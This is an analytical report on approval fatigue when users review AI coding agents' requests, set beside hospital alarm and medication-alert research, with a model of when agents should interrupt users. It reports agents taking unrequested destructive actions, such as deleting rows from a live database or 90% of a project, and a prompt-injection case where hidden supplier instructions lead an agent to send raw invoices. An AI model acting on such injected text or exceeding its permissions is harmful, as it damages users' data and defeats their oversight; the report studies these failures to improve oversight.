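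In the tests in the lower three rows, reviewing was the participants' main job, and dangerous requests were common in at least two of those tests. In Anthropic's study, people were busy with another task and danger was rare. Research on visual search would predict a lower catch rate under those conditions even if nobody was tired. Ordinary use of an agent also combines rare danger with a competing task, so catch rates of half or two-thirds are probably too high for daily work. But 13.6% may be too low for people whose own files are at risk.

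Many players who caught every threat also refused a lot of harmless commands. TechFeed reports that 35.2% of players caught every threat, but only 20.8% of those players refused a fifth or fewer of the harmless commands. This means only about 7% of all players did well on both measures, while another 7% approved everything.

Anthropic also has some evidence from real use. It had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode, the figure was 2.4%.

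This shows that manual approval doesn't stop all serious harm, but it is weaker evidence about how often people miss a dangerous request. Users chose their own mode, and some may have kept manual approval because their work was riskier, as Anthropic recommends for important changes to live systems. Also, if a user had told the agent not to ask about certain commands, a harmful one could have run in a manual session without anyone seeing a request.

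### Does scrutiny fall as requests accumulate?

Anthropic's testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the automated reviewer's catch rate stayed flat. By then, the testers were refusing dangerous commands only slightly more often than Claude Code users refuse requests in general.

However, each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures describe different people. Suppose a third of the testers read each request and catch 40% of the dangerous ones, while the others click through and catch 5%, and these rates stay constant throughout the session. Early on, the group catches about 17%. If the readers work slowly and only the clickers reach 50 requests, the late catch rate is 5%, which matches Anthropic's result even though nobody's attention has declined.

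This couldn't happen if the vendor had randomized the position of the dangerous request and made sure that every tester reached it. Anthropic doesn't say whether the vendor did this. The figure for testers who had seen 50 or more requests may also be based on few people. Unless some group did better than 17%, the overall rate of 13.6% implies that there were at most about 300 of these testers, and that about 15 of them caught the command.

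In an earlier article about how it contains its agents, Anthropic states that the more approval requests users see, the less attention they pay to each one. It cites the 93% approval rate as support, but a single average can't show a change over time.

Studies of code review follow the same reviewers as they gain experience, which avoids the problem of comparing different people. Agents often submit finished work as a pull request, a set of changes that someone must review before they become part of a shared program. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests by 400 repeat reviewers. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and their comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approvals tended to rise more among reviewers whose comments fell more.

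Approval of human-written changes fell in the same projects over the same period, so the reviewers hadn't simply become more lenient. Nor were they just seeing shorter pull requests from agents, because the typical size stayed the same. A later paper, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), likewise found that approvals rose with experience after allowing for the calendar date and the size of each change. The pattern held for only 65% of reviewers, though.

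Reviewing a pull request differs from approving a command because the reviewer sees finished work, often has more time and context, and can send the work back for changes. Neither study measured whether the approved code was good, so their findings of more approval and fewer comments don't show that reviewers caught fewer problems. *Habituation at the Gate* also found that as reviewers gained experience, their reviews took 3.5 times as long to arrive. The paper interprets this as more time in a queue and less time inspecting, but the delay doesn't show how long anyone spent reading.

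In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 33.6% of users said they had become less careful about approval requests over time. One interviewee was concerned about permissions at first, then noticed that the agent kept asking for similar things and stopped caring. Another became more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents.

Together, these findings make it likely that many users look less closely at requests as they gain experience. There is weaker evidence that they also catch fewer dangerous requests. Anthropic's study suggests they do, but an uncontrolled difference between early and late testers could explain its result. scalex.dev also reports measurable fatigue within the game's 60-second session, but a minute of timed play is a poor guide to ordinary use.

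### Do the requests cause the decline?

An experiment could test this by giving some people many requests and others few over the same length of time, then showing everyone the same dangerous request. None of these studies did that. Anthropic's comparison can't separate the number of requests from the time testers had spent working, so ordinary tiredness could produce the same decline.

Fatigue within a session also explains few of the misses in Anthropic's study. Even early on, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands. If everyone had done as well as the early group, they would have caught about 36 of the 910 commands they missed. Some testers may have arrived habituated by years of dismissing similar boxes, but the study can't show this because it had no comparison group without that history.

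Users may also check less because they have learned that the agent is reliable. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 31.8% of respondents said they oversee an agent less closely after it has performed well. That may be sensible if its errors are rare and easy to undo. Experienced code reviewers could approve more agent changes for the same reason, and they would be right to do so if they had learned which kinds are sound.

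Some users may have shifted their attention from approval requests to monitoring the agent's work. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions. Experienced users let the agent proceed without approval more often, but they also interrupted it more often during complex tasks. Watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong is still supervision, but it works poorly for actions that cause immediate harm, such as sending a password to a stranger.

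Time pressure may also cause rubber-stamping. One practitioner described having three hours to deliver something and deciding not to read anything the agent produced. This person might have read just as little if the agent had asked for approval only once. Another complained that having to click every ten seconds "defeats the point of being faster".

General carelessness is a less convincing explanation, because developers who review code carefully don't seem to be as careful with the commands that produce it. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of the developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

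Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents were more likely than others to approve actions without close review (70% against 43%), so not knowing the risks doesn't by itself explain careless approval. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents, but the survey can't show whether the knowledge or the careless approval came first.

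The best support for a causal link comes from older research on warnings. In the phone experiment by Vance and colleagues, changing the warnings' appearance slowed the decline, so repeating the same screen probably caused part of it. Approval requests from AI agents are also repetitive and usually harmless, so they probably have a similar effect, but nobody has measured its size.

### Requests that show a command and not its effect

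People may also approve a dangerous request because they don't understand it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives an example from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. A user asked it to replace one word in a file. The approval request showed a chain of shell commands that checked whether the file existed, printed an error if it didn't, made the replacement and searched the file afterward. The request also included an option to stop asking about the editing command in future. A user would need to know shell syntax to see that the effect of the commands was to change one word.

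Sometimes even an expert couldn't judge an approval request from its text. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note mislead the agent into copying the raw invoices into a file and asking to send it to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary. The request is dangerous only because of what the agent put in the file several steps earlier.

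Their experiment suggests that such gaps account for many wrong approvals. They divided the 80 volunteers into four groups, each of which saw a different version of the requests:

| What the reviewer saw | Dangerous requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
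| The user's instructions and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

All four groups made the same number of decisions, so the number of requests can't explain the results. Participants' scores on questions about what they had seen also rose, from 57.1% with the short description to 81.7% when the request included the consequence. Each group had only 20 people, and the difference between the last two versions could be due to chance, but the overall drop from 55.0% to 24.2% is large.

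Better information takes longer to read, though. Someone who handles 100 requests a day would spend about 27 minutes on them with the short description and 64 minutes with the full log. The user might well respond by skimming, in which case a change meant to reduce misunderstanding would add to fatigue.

Misunderstanding doesn't explain why the same person would get worse during a session. It also doesn't easily explain the most frequently missed threat in the browser game, a command that ran a malicious script. About two-thirds of players approved the command even though the script was printed on the screen above the request. They may not have understood the script, but they had only one minute for the whole game, so many probably didn't read it.

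Even fresh reviewers miss many dangers, probably in large part because of misunderstanding. Repetition and time pressure better explain a later decline in their performance. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in the code, were less likely to approve four kinds of sensitive action, including destructive commands, without close review. Inspecting diffs may help with both problems, but people who do it may already be more careful.

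### Avoiding the requests altogether

Users can also stop the requests from appearing, most simply by creating an allow-rule, a setting that lets a type of action run without approval. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created at least one for shell commands, and Anthropic says the share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Many of these rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% of users allow any shell command, and another 43% allow any program written in a language such as Python. A Python program can delete files or send them elsewhere, so a user who allows any of them to run is allowing almost anything. Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule, so the share of active users who had effectively switched off the protection is either 48%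 or about 24%.

Some users go further and stop the agent from asking. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. These choices can last longer than users intend. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* points out that each "always allow" click expands what an agent may do, and that current systems don't consistently narrow it again.

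This affects how to interpret the 97% approval rate. Allow-rules mostly remove routine requests that users would have approved anyway, which should leave a larger share of questionable ones and lower the approval rate. The rate rose instead, possibly because users were reading less or because other changes, such as better models, outweighed the effect of the rules.

The settings data are also more direct evidence than the catch rates that frequent requests change behaviour. A user who clicks "don't ask again" is trying to avoid more requests. Anthropic says many people set up broad rules for convenience, and that the software company Gusto adopted auto mode because fatigue was pushing its engineers to bypass the checks entirely. But some users turn off requests because they run the agent in a sandbox, where it can do less damage. Several practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* described doing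 this, and it may be safer than approving every request on an unprotected machine.

Reports of damage show what can happen without such protection. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed 290 public reports, from February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 158 were incidents with confirmed harm, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. The researchers judged that a failure of user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request didn't tell the user enough to make an informed choice, so six must have involved both.

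One user of the coding agent Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that it could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

The paper concludes that excessive and uninformative requests drive users to allow everything. The reports are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it. About 70% came from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults, and people are more likely to post about a lost project than about a request they sensibly refused. The classification also has no category for users who saw a clear request and approved it without reading it, so the reports can't show how much of the damage rubber-stamping caused.

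## What has reduced alarm and alert fatigue in hospitals?

In 2013 the Joint Commission made alarm safety a national goal for US hospitals. Since then, hospitals have tried to make monitors more accurate, change the limits that trigger alarms, and interrupt staff less often. Researchers usually judge these changes by counting alarms. Having fewer alarms may help patients sleep, but it relieves alarm fatigue only if staff respond better to the alarms that remain.

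### Better signals

If an electrode on a patient's skin dries out or comes loose, the monitor may register the resulting noise as an abnormal rhythm or lose the reading. Nurses can prevent some of these problems by preparing the skin, placing the electrodes carefully and replacing them regularly.

*Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) reviewed nine studies published since 2020. A burn unit that replaced electrodes daily reported a sustained fall in non-actionable alarms, and a surgical intensive care unit reported significantly fewer technical alarms. But both units also trained their nurses in alarm management, so the effect of the electrodes can't be separated from that of the training.

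Electrode care should help most where many alarms are technical, as in the Swedish emergency departments. It would have done less in San Francisco, where Drew and colleagues found that few of the false alarms had a poor signal. Software that checked every lead could have avoided most of the false asystole alarms there, because at least one lead usually showed a heartbeat. Such software would need testing on real cardiac arrests, because noise in one lead might look like a heartbeat.

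### Limits that fit the patient

The San Francisco patient whose heart rate hovered around the default limit of 130 beats per minute set off more than 15,000 high-heart-rate alarms. A limit of 150 would have prevented most of them, but then no alarm would have sounded for a real rise until the rate passed 150.

The largest effect in Ferreira and colleagues' review was in an American children's unit, where non-actionable alarms fell by up to 43% after the unit adjusted its heart-rate and breathing-rate limits by about 15%. In another of the review's nine studies, total alarms rose after staff fitted the limits to each patient. The increase isn't necessarily a failure, since the right limit for a patient may be narrower than the default. The review also cites a meta-analysis in which alarm interventions had only a small overall effect on the number of alarms, with large differences between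 studies.

Alarm limits fitted to a patient also go out of date. A patient who returns from surgery with a fast heart rate and low blood pressure may need different limits a few hours later, so someone has to keep checking the limits. A nurse who is tired of alarms may not get round to it.

In *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018) tried to solve this with a reminder. They installed a program called Alarm Advisor on every monitor in a 56-bed medical intensive care unit. If staff had silenced the same alarm five times in 30 minutes, or the patient had spent more than 20% of that time beyond the alarm limit, a window appeared the next time someone pressed the silence button at the bedside. The nurse could change the limit there or close the window, but the program never changed a limit by itself.

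The researchers compared two months before the installation with two months after it:

| Alarms that the program addressed | Per monitored hour, before | Per monitored hour, after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart rate | 1.00 | 0.91 | 9.3% |
| Breathing rate | 1.46 | 1.29 | 11.8% |
| Arterial pressure | 5.36 | 4.51 | 15.9% |
| Oxygen | 1.10 | 1.09 | 0.3% (not significant) |
| All four types | 3.82 | 3.64 | 4.7% |

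Medium- and high-priority alarms fell only slightly overall, from about 155 to 151 a day per monitored bed. Arterial pressure alarms fell most, but only some patients had the line in an artery that this monitoring requires. Oxygen alarms barely changed, possibly because the unit had relaxed their settings the year before.

The nurses' survey answers were more encouraging. After the installation, they reported spending less time on non-actionable alarms, and fewer said they had come across an important alarm that someone had ignored. But the survey relied on volunteers, and nobody timed their responses to alarms. The study also had no comparison unit, and Philips, which makes the program, trained the nurses and employed at least one of the researchers.

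### Waiting before the alarm sounds

An alarm delay keeps the monitor silent unless a reading stays outside its limit for a set time. If a patient's oxygen level drops below the limit ten times in a shift, for 4, 6, 7, 9, 11, 12, 14, 20, 45 and 180 seconds, a monitor with no delay sounds ten times. With a ten-second delay, it sounds six times, because four of the drops end sooner. With a 15-second delay, it sounds three times.

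If only the three-minute dip needs treatment, the longer delay prevents seven needless alarms and makes the one necessary alarm sound 15 seconds later. In the Dutch newborn unit, the median low-oxygen alarm lasted ten seconds, so delaying alarms by ten more seconds would have removed about half of them.

Delaying an alarm delays help in a real emergency, which may be acceptable for a slow fall in oxygen but not for a stopped heart. The monitor can also miss repeated short events. With a 15-second delay, a patient whose reading drops below the limit for 12 seconds of every minute would spend a fifth of the time below it without setting off an alarm.

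Hospitals often combine a lower alarm limit, which prevents alarms for shallow dips, with a delay, which prevents alarms for short ones. In February 2016, the unit that Ruppel and colleagues studied lowered its oxygen limit from 90% to 88% and lengthened the delay from 10 to 15 seconds. They describe these changes as background and don't report the effects.

### Silent messages and fewer monitors

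Hospitals can also replace an audible alarm with a message on the screen. The same unit did this in 2014 for premature heartbeats, which doctors no longer routinely suppress with drugs. The San Francisco hospital had silenced most of its monitor alarms, but the rest still sounded several times an hour at each occupied bed.

A silent message on a screen can go unseen, as may have happened with the hallway signs in the Boston case. It is therefore suitable only for information that can wait until someone next checks the monitor.

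Taking low-risk patients off monitors would remove all their alarms. Take the detector from the earlier example, which catches 99% of real events and gives a false alarm in 5% of the other checks. Suppose a ward monitors 10 high-risk patients, with an event in 1 of every 100 checks, and 30 low-risk patients, with an event in 1 of every 10,000. After 1,000 checks per patient, we would expect:

| | All 40 patients monitored | Only the 10 high-risk patients monitored |
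|---|---|---|
| Alarms | 2,097 | 594 |
| Share of alarms that are true | 4.9% | 16.7% |
| Real events with no monitor watching | 0 | 3 of 103 |

The ward would have 72% fewer alarms but would leave three real events unmonitored. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how soon someone would notice those events anyway and how well the hospital can identify low-risk patients. Ferreira and colleagues sort the interventions they found into five groups, and choosing which patients to monitor isn't one of them.

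### Doing several things at once

Many units combine these measures with training in a "bundle". Combining them makes sense on a ward because different measures remove different alarms, but it makes the research hard to interpret.

*Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units* (Ong, Vidanes and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 publications on noise and alarms and found no good evidence that bundles of measures work better than single measures. The studies differed too much for their results to be combined. Only eight were original reports, and two of those described the same German programme. Sound levels fell modestly in that programme, but the benefit was smaller after adjustment for workload and had partly faded at follow-up. Staff didn't report a significant improvement in their overall exposure to noise.

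Ferreira and colleagues had similar difficulties. Most of the nine studies they included were quality improvement projects or observational research, usually in one unit, and none was a large randomised trial across several hospitals. A unit that starts such a project after an unusually noisy period may well become quieter even if the project has no effect, and successful projects are more likely to be published.

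### Removing medication alerts

Hospitals can reduce prescribing alerts by turning off those for less severe drug interactions, because the software's database already grades interactions by severity. In January 2014, Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center in Baltimore stopped showing alerts for intermediate interactions and kept those for severe ones. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compared the five months before the change with the five months after.

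The share of medication orders that set off an alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. Prescribers accepted alerts for 7.4% of those orders, up from 5.3%, where accepting meant erasing the order. To see how they responded to each type, the researchers looked separately at orders with only one alert:

| Type of alert | Alerts before | Accepted before | Alerts after | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
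| Drug interaction | 19,217 | 398 (2.1%) | 4,461 | 175 (3.9%) |
| Duplicate drug | 18,544 | 1,429 (7.7%) | 23,290 | 1,799 (7.7%) |
| Drug allergy | 2,274 | 486 (21.4%) | 2,199 | 394 (17.9%) |

The acceptance rate for interaction alerts nearly doubled, but this doesn't show that prescribers were paying more attention. Severe and intermediate alerts couldn't be separated in the data from the earlier period. If prescribers had accepted 3.9% of severe alerts all along and about 1.5% of intermediate ones, the average before the change would have been 2.1%. Removing the intermediate alerts would then have raised the rate without changing anyone's behaviour.

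The other types of alert provide a better test. The hospital had hoped that with fewer interaction alerts, prescribers would take more notice of the rest. Acceptance of duplicate-drug alerts didn't change, and acceptance of allergy alerts fell. Two earlier studies cited in the paper also reduced the number of alerts and found no change in the share that prescribers accepted.

Prescribers also erased about 220 fewer orders after a single interaction alert. Some of those orders may have been harmless, and prescribers may have re-entered some orders they erased, which the study couldn't detect. But some of the removed alerts may have prevented injuries, which the study didn't measure. Research cited in the study found that warning only about the most obvious drugs that lengthen the QT interval would identify fewer than half of the patients at risk of a dangerous heart rhythm.

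Fixing specific faults in alert software may be safer than turning off a whole severity level of alerts. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, one combination of two kinds of blood thinner accounted for 49.8% of the very severe alerts at the hospital studied. The study attributes false alerts partly to the software checking for interactions over too long a period, so a patient who had just switched from one blood thinner to the other might set off a warning about taking both. Shortening the period could remove many of these alerts and keep the warning for patients who are taking both.

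### Sending alerts to pharmacists

*Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design* (Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng, 2019) reviewed 39 articles on medication alerts. It counted an alert as accepted only if the prescription changed. A promise to monitor the patient didn't count, because one study had found evidence of monitoring after only 36% of such promises.

Researchers measure acceptance of alerts in two ways. Some count clicks in the alert window, while others search the patient's record for later changes. In three studies that did both, the record search gave a rate about twice as high on average. In one of them, acceptance was 18% by clicks and 47% by the record. A hospital could therefore appear to double its acceptance rate by switching from counting clicks to searching records.

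Hussain and colleagues limited their main comparison to the 22 record-search studies. Prescribers accepted 38.67% of the advice from pop-up windows that interrupted them, compared with 61.57% from other designs. Only seven studies used another design. Four sent the alert to a pharmacist, two sent prescribers a fax or letter, and one let the prescriber request the check. The statistical test treated these seven as one group. Sending alerts to pharmacists was the only alternative that seemed to raise acceptance, but that finding comes from looking at a plot of the results.

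Pharmacists may do better because a prescriber finds it harder to dismiss a colleague than a window. They also filter the alerts. In *Detection of Drug-Related Problems through a Clinical Decision Support System*, a team of clinical pharmacists received 3,612 technically valid alerts. They contacted physicians about 1,070 of them, and physicians accepted the advice in 699 cases:

| | Critical alerts | Non-critical alerts |
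|---|---|---|
| Valid alerts | 1,554 | 2,058 |
| Pharmacist gave advice | 594 (38.2%) | 476 (23.1%) |
| Physician accepted the advice | 423 (71.2%) | 276 (58.0%) |
| Accepted advice as a share of valid alerts | 27% | 13% |

The 71% acceptance rate is far higher than the usual rate for pop-ups, mostly because it excludes the alerts that the pharmacist dismissed. Only 27% of the critical alerts led to accepted advice. The filtering still helped physicians, who dealt with 1,070 pieces of advice instead of 3,612 warnings. But hospitals have to pay pharmacists to read every alert, and physicians never hear about a danger that the pharmacist overlooks. Pharmacists might also tire of the alerts, although they read them as their main task rather than in the middle of writing an order.

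### Sorting alerts by severity

Tiering keeps the alerts but varies how much they interrupt the doctor, depending on how serious the danger is. A typical system blocks the most dangerous drug combinations with a hard stop, which the doctor can't override. It shows a pop-up that the doctor can override for less dangerous combinations, and a message that doesn't stop the order for the least serious ones.

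*Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic medical centres over a year. Both used the same service to check for interactions, but only one tiered its alerts by severity. The study covered 71,350 alerts, and prescribers complied with 29% of them at the tiered site and 10% at the other.

| Severity | Accepted at the tiered site | Accepted at the untiered site |
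|---|---|---|
| Most severe | 100% | 34% |
| Moderately severe | 29% | 10% |

The 100% doesn't measure attention, because these alerts were hard stops that prescribers could not override. The 34% is more informative. Prescribers went ahead with about two-thirds of the most dangerous combinations when these produced the same kind of alert as everything else.

The middle row of alerts offers a fairer comparison of behaviour, since prescribers at the tiered site complied nearly three times as often even though no hard stop forced them to. A conference slide, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, suggests that they had less alert fatigue because fewer alerts interrupted them. That fits the data, but the two hospitals also had different doctors, patients and ordering software. Paterno and colleagues didn't follow one hospital as it switched from untiered to tiered alerts, so they couldn't rule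 out that prescribers at the tiered site had always been more compliant.

Hussain and colleagues found no evidence in the studies they reviewed that tiering raised acceptance. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because Hussain's team excluded hard stops and counted pop-ups as tiered even if they differed only in how they indicated risk. A pop-up headed "Danger" interrupts a doctor as much as one headed "Caution", so if tiering works by reducing interruptions, changing only the label should help little.

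### When an alert is too hard to override

A hard stop guarantees compliance, so it seems suited to the most dangerous drug interactions. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes the randomised warfarin trial mentioned earlier, which tested a near-hard stop at two University of Pennsylvania hospitals. The antibiotic in the trial was trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, and patients who take it with warfarin are much more likely to bleed.

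The trial assigned nearly 2,000 resident physicians and nurse practitioners to two groups. When clinicians in the intervention group tried to order one drug for a patient on the other, the software blocked the order and displayed a message that the combination was prohibited unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. They could override the block by phoning a pharmacist or by stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular type of pneumonia. In the control group, the order went through and a pharmacist phoned the clinician about the risk.

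The researchers defined the desired response as not reordering the drug within ten minutes. Clinicians responded this way after 57% of the 194 alerts in the intervention group, compared with 13.5% of the 148 orders in the control group that would have triggered an alert. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then steadily declined. Repetition of this one alert probably doesn't fully explain the decline, because the 55 clinicians who triggered it saw it only about 3.5 times each on average. They may have learned to bypass it or been used to dismissing other alerts.

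The university's ethics board stopped the trial after six months because four patients had gone without treatment they needed:

- One received the antibiotic three days late.
- One critically ill patient didn't receive the antibiotic as a preventive treatment.
- Two received warfarin late, one by a day and the other by three days.

The alerts involved only 52 patients in the intervention group, and four of them, about 1 in 13, had treatment delayed or omitted. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reported that none of the four came to harm. But a few days without warfarin can allow a clot to form, and the board judged the risk serious enough to end the trial. The board had originally questioned whether denying the alert to the control group was ethical.

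The wording may have contributed. When a clinician ordered warfarin for a patient already on the antibiotic, the message instructed them to stop the antibiotic, and its directions for requesting an exception covered only the antibiotic. The trial's measure of success had a related weakness, since it would also have counted giving up on a drug the patient needed as the desired response.

We still don't know whether the block did more good than harm. Strom and Schinnar point out that someone would have to review the records of patients who received both drugs to find out how many had bled. If the block prevented several serious bleeds, the four delays might have been acceptable.

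### Fewer alarms, better responses or less harm?

Hospitals can clearly reduce the number of alarms and alerts, though the size of the reduction varies widely. There is less evidence that staff then respond better. Ruppel's survey and the comparison of tiered and untiered sites suggest that they do, but neither study can separate the effect of the change from other differences. The Baltimore study most directly tested whether reducing one kind of alert makes staff more attentive to the others, and found no improvement.

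Almost no studies have shown that reducing alarm or alert fatigue reduces harm to patients. O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies of interaction alerts. Eighteen covered ways to reduce fatigue, but only five of the 44 assessed clinical outcomes. Ferreira and colleagues found that studies of monitor alarms rarely measured patient outcomes, and they warn against treating fewer alarms as proof of greater safety.

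A small study can't rule out harm by finding no adverse events. Ruppel and colleagues found no alarm-related adverse events among 677 patients before the software was introduced or 659 afterwards. With no events in 659 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 220 (the upper 95% confidence limit), or about 45 events a year in a hospital that treats 10,000 such patients annually.

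## Which agent actions should interrupt a person, and when?

Hospitals that tier medication alerts have to decide which dangers justify interrupting a doctor, and developers of AI agents have to decide which kinds of action justify interrupting a user. An approval request may prevent a loss, but it takes time and may leave the user less attentive to the next one. An agent should therefore ask only if the loss the request is likely to prevent outweighs these drawbacks.

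### A rule for when to ask

Suppose an agent is about to act. Whether it should ask first depends on four quantities:

- p, the chance that the user doesn't want the action
- L, the loss if an unwanted action goes ahead, after any undo
- d, the chance that the user stops an unwanted action when asked
- c, the cost of interrupting the user.

Without a request, the expected loss is p × L. A request prevents only the part that the user catches, so the agent should ask when

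p × L × d > c

Suppose p is 1% and d is 17%, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught early in a session. If an unwanted action would cost $50,000, a request prevents an expected loss of $85 (0.01 × 50,000 × 0.17). If it would cost $2, a request prevents an expected loss of about a third of a cent.

In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people took a median of 16 seconds to decide on a request with a short description. For someone whose time is worth $100 an hour, that costs about 45 cents. Asking about the $50,000 action is clearly worthwhile, while asking about the $2 action costs more than 100 times what it saves. With these figures, the break-even loss is about $265. (A fuller calculation would add the cost of broken concentration and of harmless actions that the user refuses by mistake.)

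If d fell to 5%, the break-even loss would rise to $900. The agent should then ask about fewer actions because asking would achieve less, even though the actions would be no safer.

Asking doesn't make the $50,000 action safe either. Its expected loss is $500 without a request, and $415 of that remains with one. Suppose the user could do the job by hand in $20 worth of time, and would never do something they didn't want:

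| Option | Expected loss | Cost of the user's time | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the agent act | $500 | $0 | $500 |
| Have the agent ask first | $415 | $0.45 | $415.45 |
| Leave the job to the user | $0 | $20 | $20 |

Asking is better than not asking, but leaving the job to the user is far better than both. The $0 is optimistic because people also make mistakes by hand, but the gap is large enough that a few mistakes wouldn't change the ranking. Being able to undo the damage would also help more than asking. If a backup cut the loss from $50,000 to $500, the expected loss would fall to $5, whether or not anyone read the request.

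### Where the rule comes from

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, a 1999 paper by Horvitz at Microsoft Research, describes a program called LookOut that read a user's email and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule a meeting. LookOut could do nothing, ask the user, or open the calendar and fill in an appointment. It chose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

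Suppose the outcomes have these values:

| | User wants the appointment | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.8 |

If g is the probability that the user wants the appointment, the expected value is g for acting, 0.7 + 0.2g for asking, and 0.8 − 0.4g for doing nothing. Doing nothing is best when g is below about 17%, asking is best from there to 87.5%, and acting is best above that. A needless appointment is easy to delete, but if an unwanted action were much worse, with a value of −9 instead of 0, the threshold for acting rather than asking would rise to about 99%.

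*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to language models deciding whether to ask a clarifying question. Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight to London, and the agent is 70% sure that they want a direct one. If the right flight is worth 10 and the wrong one nothing, booking now has an expected value of 7. Asking and getting a correct answer raises that to 10, so the question is worth 3, and the agent should ask if the burden of interrupting the user is less than that. If the agent were 95% sure, the question would be worth only 0.5.

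This example sets d to 1, so the value of the question is p × L (0.3 × 10). Setting d to 1 is reasonable for a question about flights, where the user has to choose an answer and probably cares which one. It is far too optimistic for a routine approval request, which the user can approve without thinking.

In Dong's method, the model itself estimates how likely each possible preference is and how each possible answer to a question would change its choice. The method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 test conditions, which included guessing games, medical diagnosis and online shopping. But the experiments used a fixed penalty for each question, so they couldn't account for users becoming less attentive as the questions continue.

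### What one request costs the next

*The security cost of cheap user interaction* treats attention as a scarce resource and argues that every false alarm or unnecessary prompt leaves less of it for everything else. Economists call this a negative externality. A program loses little by asking a needless question, but the user may later miss a warning that matters because of it.

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions, two of them dangerous. It could ask the user about all 100, or a sorter could pick out five for the user to review. Suppose the sorter forwards only 80% of dangerous actions, and the user catches 5% of dangerous actions when reviewing 100 requests and 17% when reviewing five. The 5% and 17% are the late and early catch rates from Anthropic's test.

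| | Ask about all 100 | Ask about the sorter's five |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions the user sees, on average | 2 | 1.6 |
| Chance of catching each one | 5% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions caught, on average | 0.10 | 0.27 |
| Dangerous actions that go ahead, on average | 1.90 | 1.73 |

With the sorter, the user catches nearly three times as many dangerous actions while reading a twentieth of the requests. If s is the share of dangerous actions that the sorter forwards, the two approaches catch the same number when 2 × s × 0.17 = 0.10, so s is about 29%. Even with a poor sorter, the user would catch more dangerous actions than by being asked about everything, as long as it forwards more than 29% of them.

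These figures are illustrative, and they understate how many dangerous actions users would catch if asked about everything, because users would presumably review the first requests as carefully as Anthropic's early testers did. If they caught 17% in the first 50 requests and 5% in the rest, they would catch 0.22 dangerous actions on average, and the sorter would have to forward about 65% of dangerous actions to match that. The result also assumes that the requests themselves cause the decline in the share caught, which nobody has shown directly for AI agents. In both versions, most dangerous actions still go ahead, so neither approach is enough where the possible loss is severe.

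The same figures can be used to estimate the rough cost of a needless request. A fall from 17% to 5% over 50 requests is about 0.24 percentage points per request. If the $50,000 action, with its expected loss of $500, comes later in the session, each earlier request reduces the value of the protection on that action by about $1.20. This is more than the 45 cents of time the request takes, and it should be included in c.

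In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated this effect with 125 actions that a coding agent might take. An automated guard scored each action for risk and forwarded the riskier ones to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer was fully reliable up to a set number of requests, then lost two percentage points of reliability with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%.

| Requests before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to forward | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard forwards everything |
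|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, forwarding everything let more danger through than forwarding about two-thirds of the actions. Turan acknowledges that this result follows from assuming that the reviewer tires. The 64% to 72% range also shouldn't serve as a target, because Turan chose hard cases, and 83 of the 125 actions (66%) needed approval or blocking. Ordinary agents mostly take harmless actions, so the best share to forward would probably be much lower.

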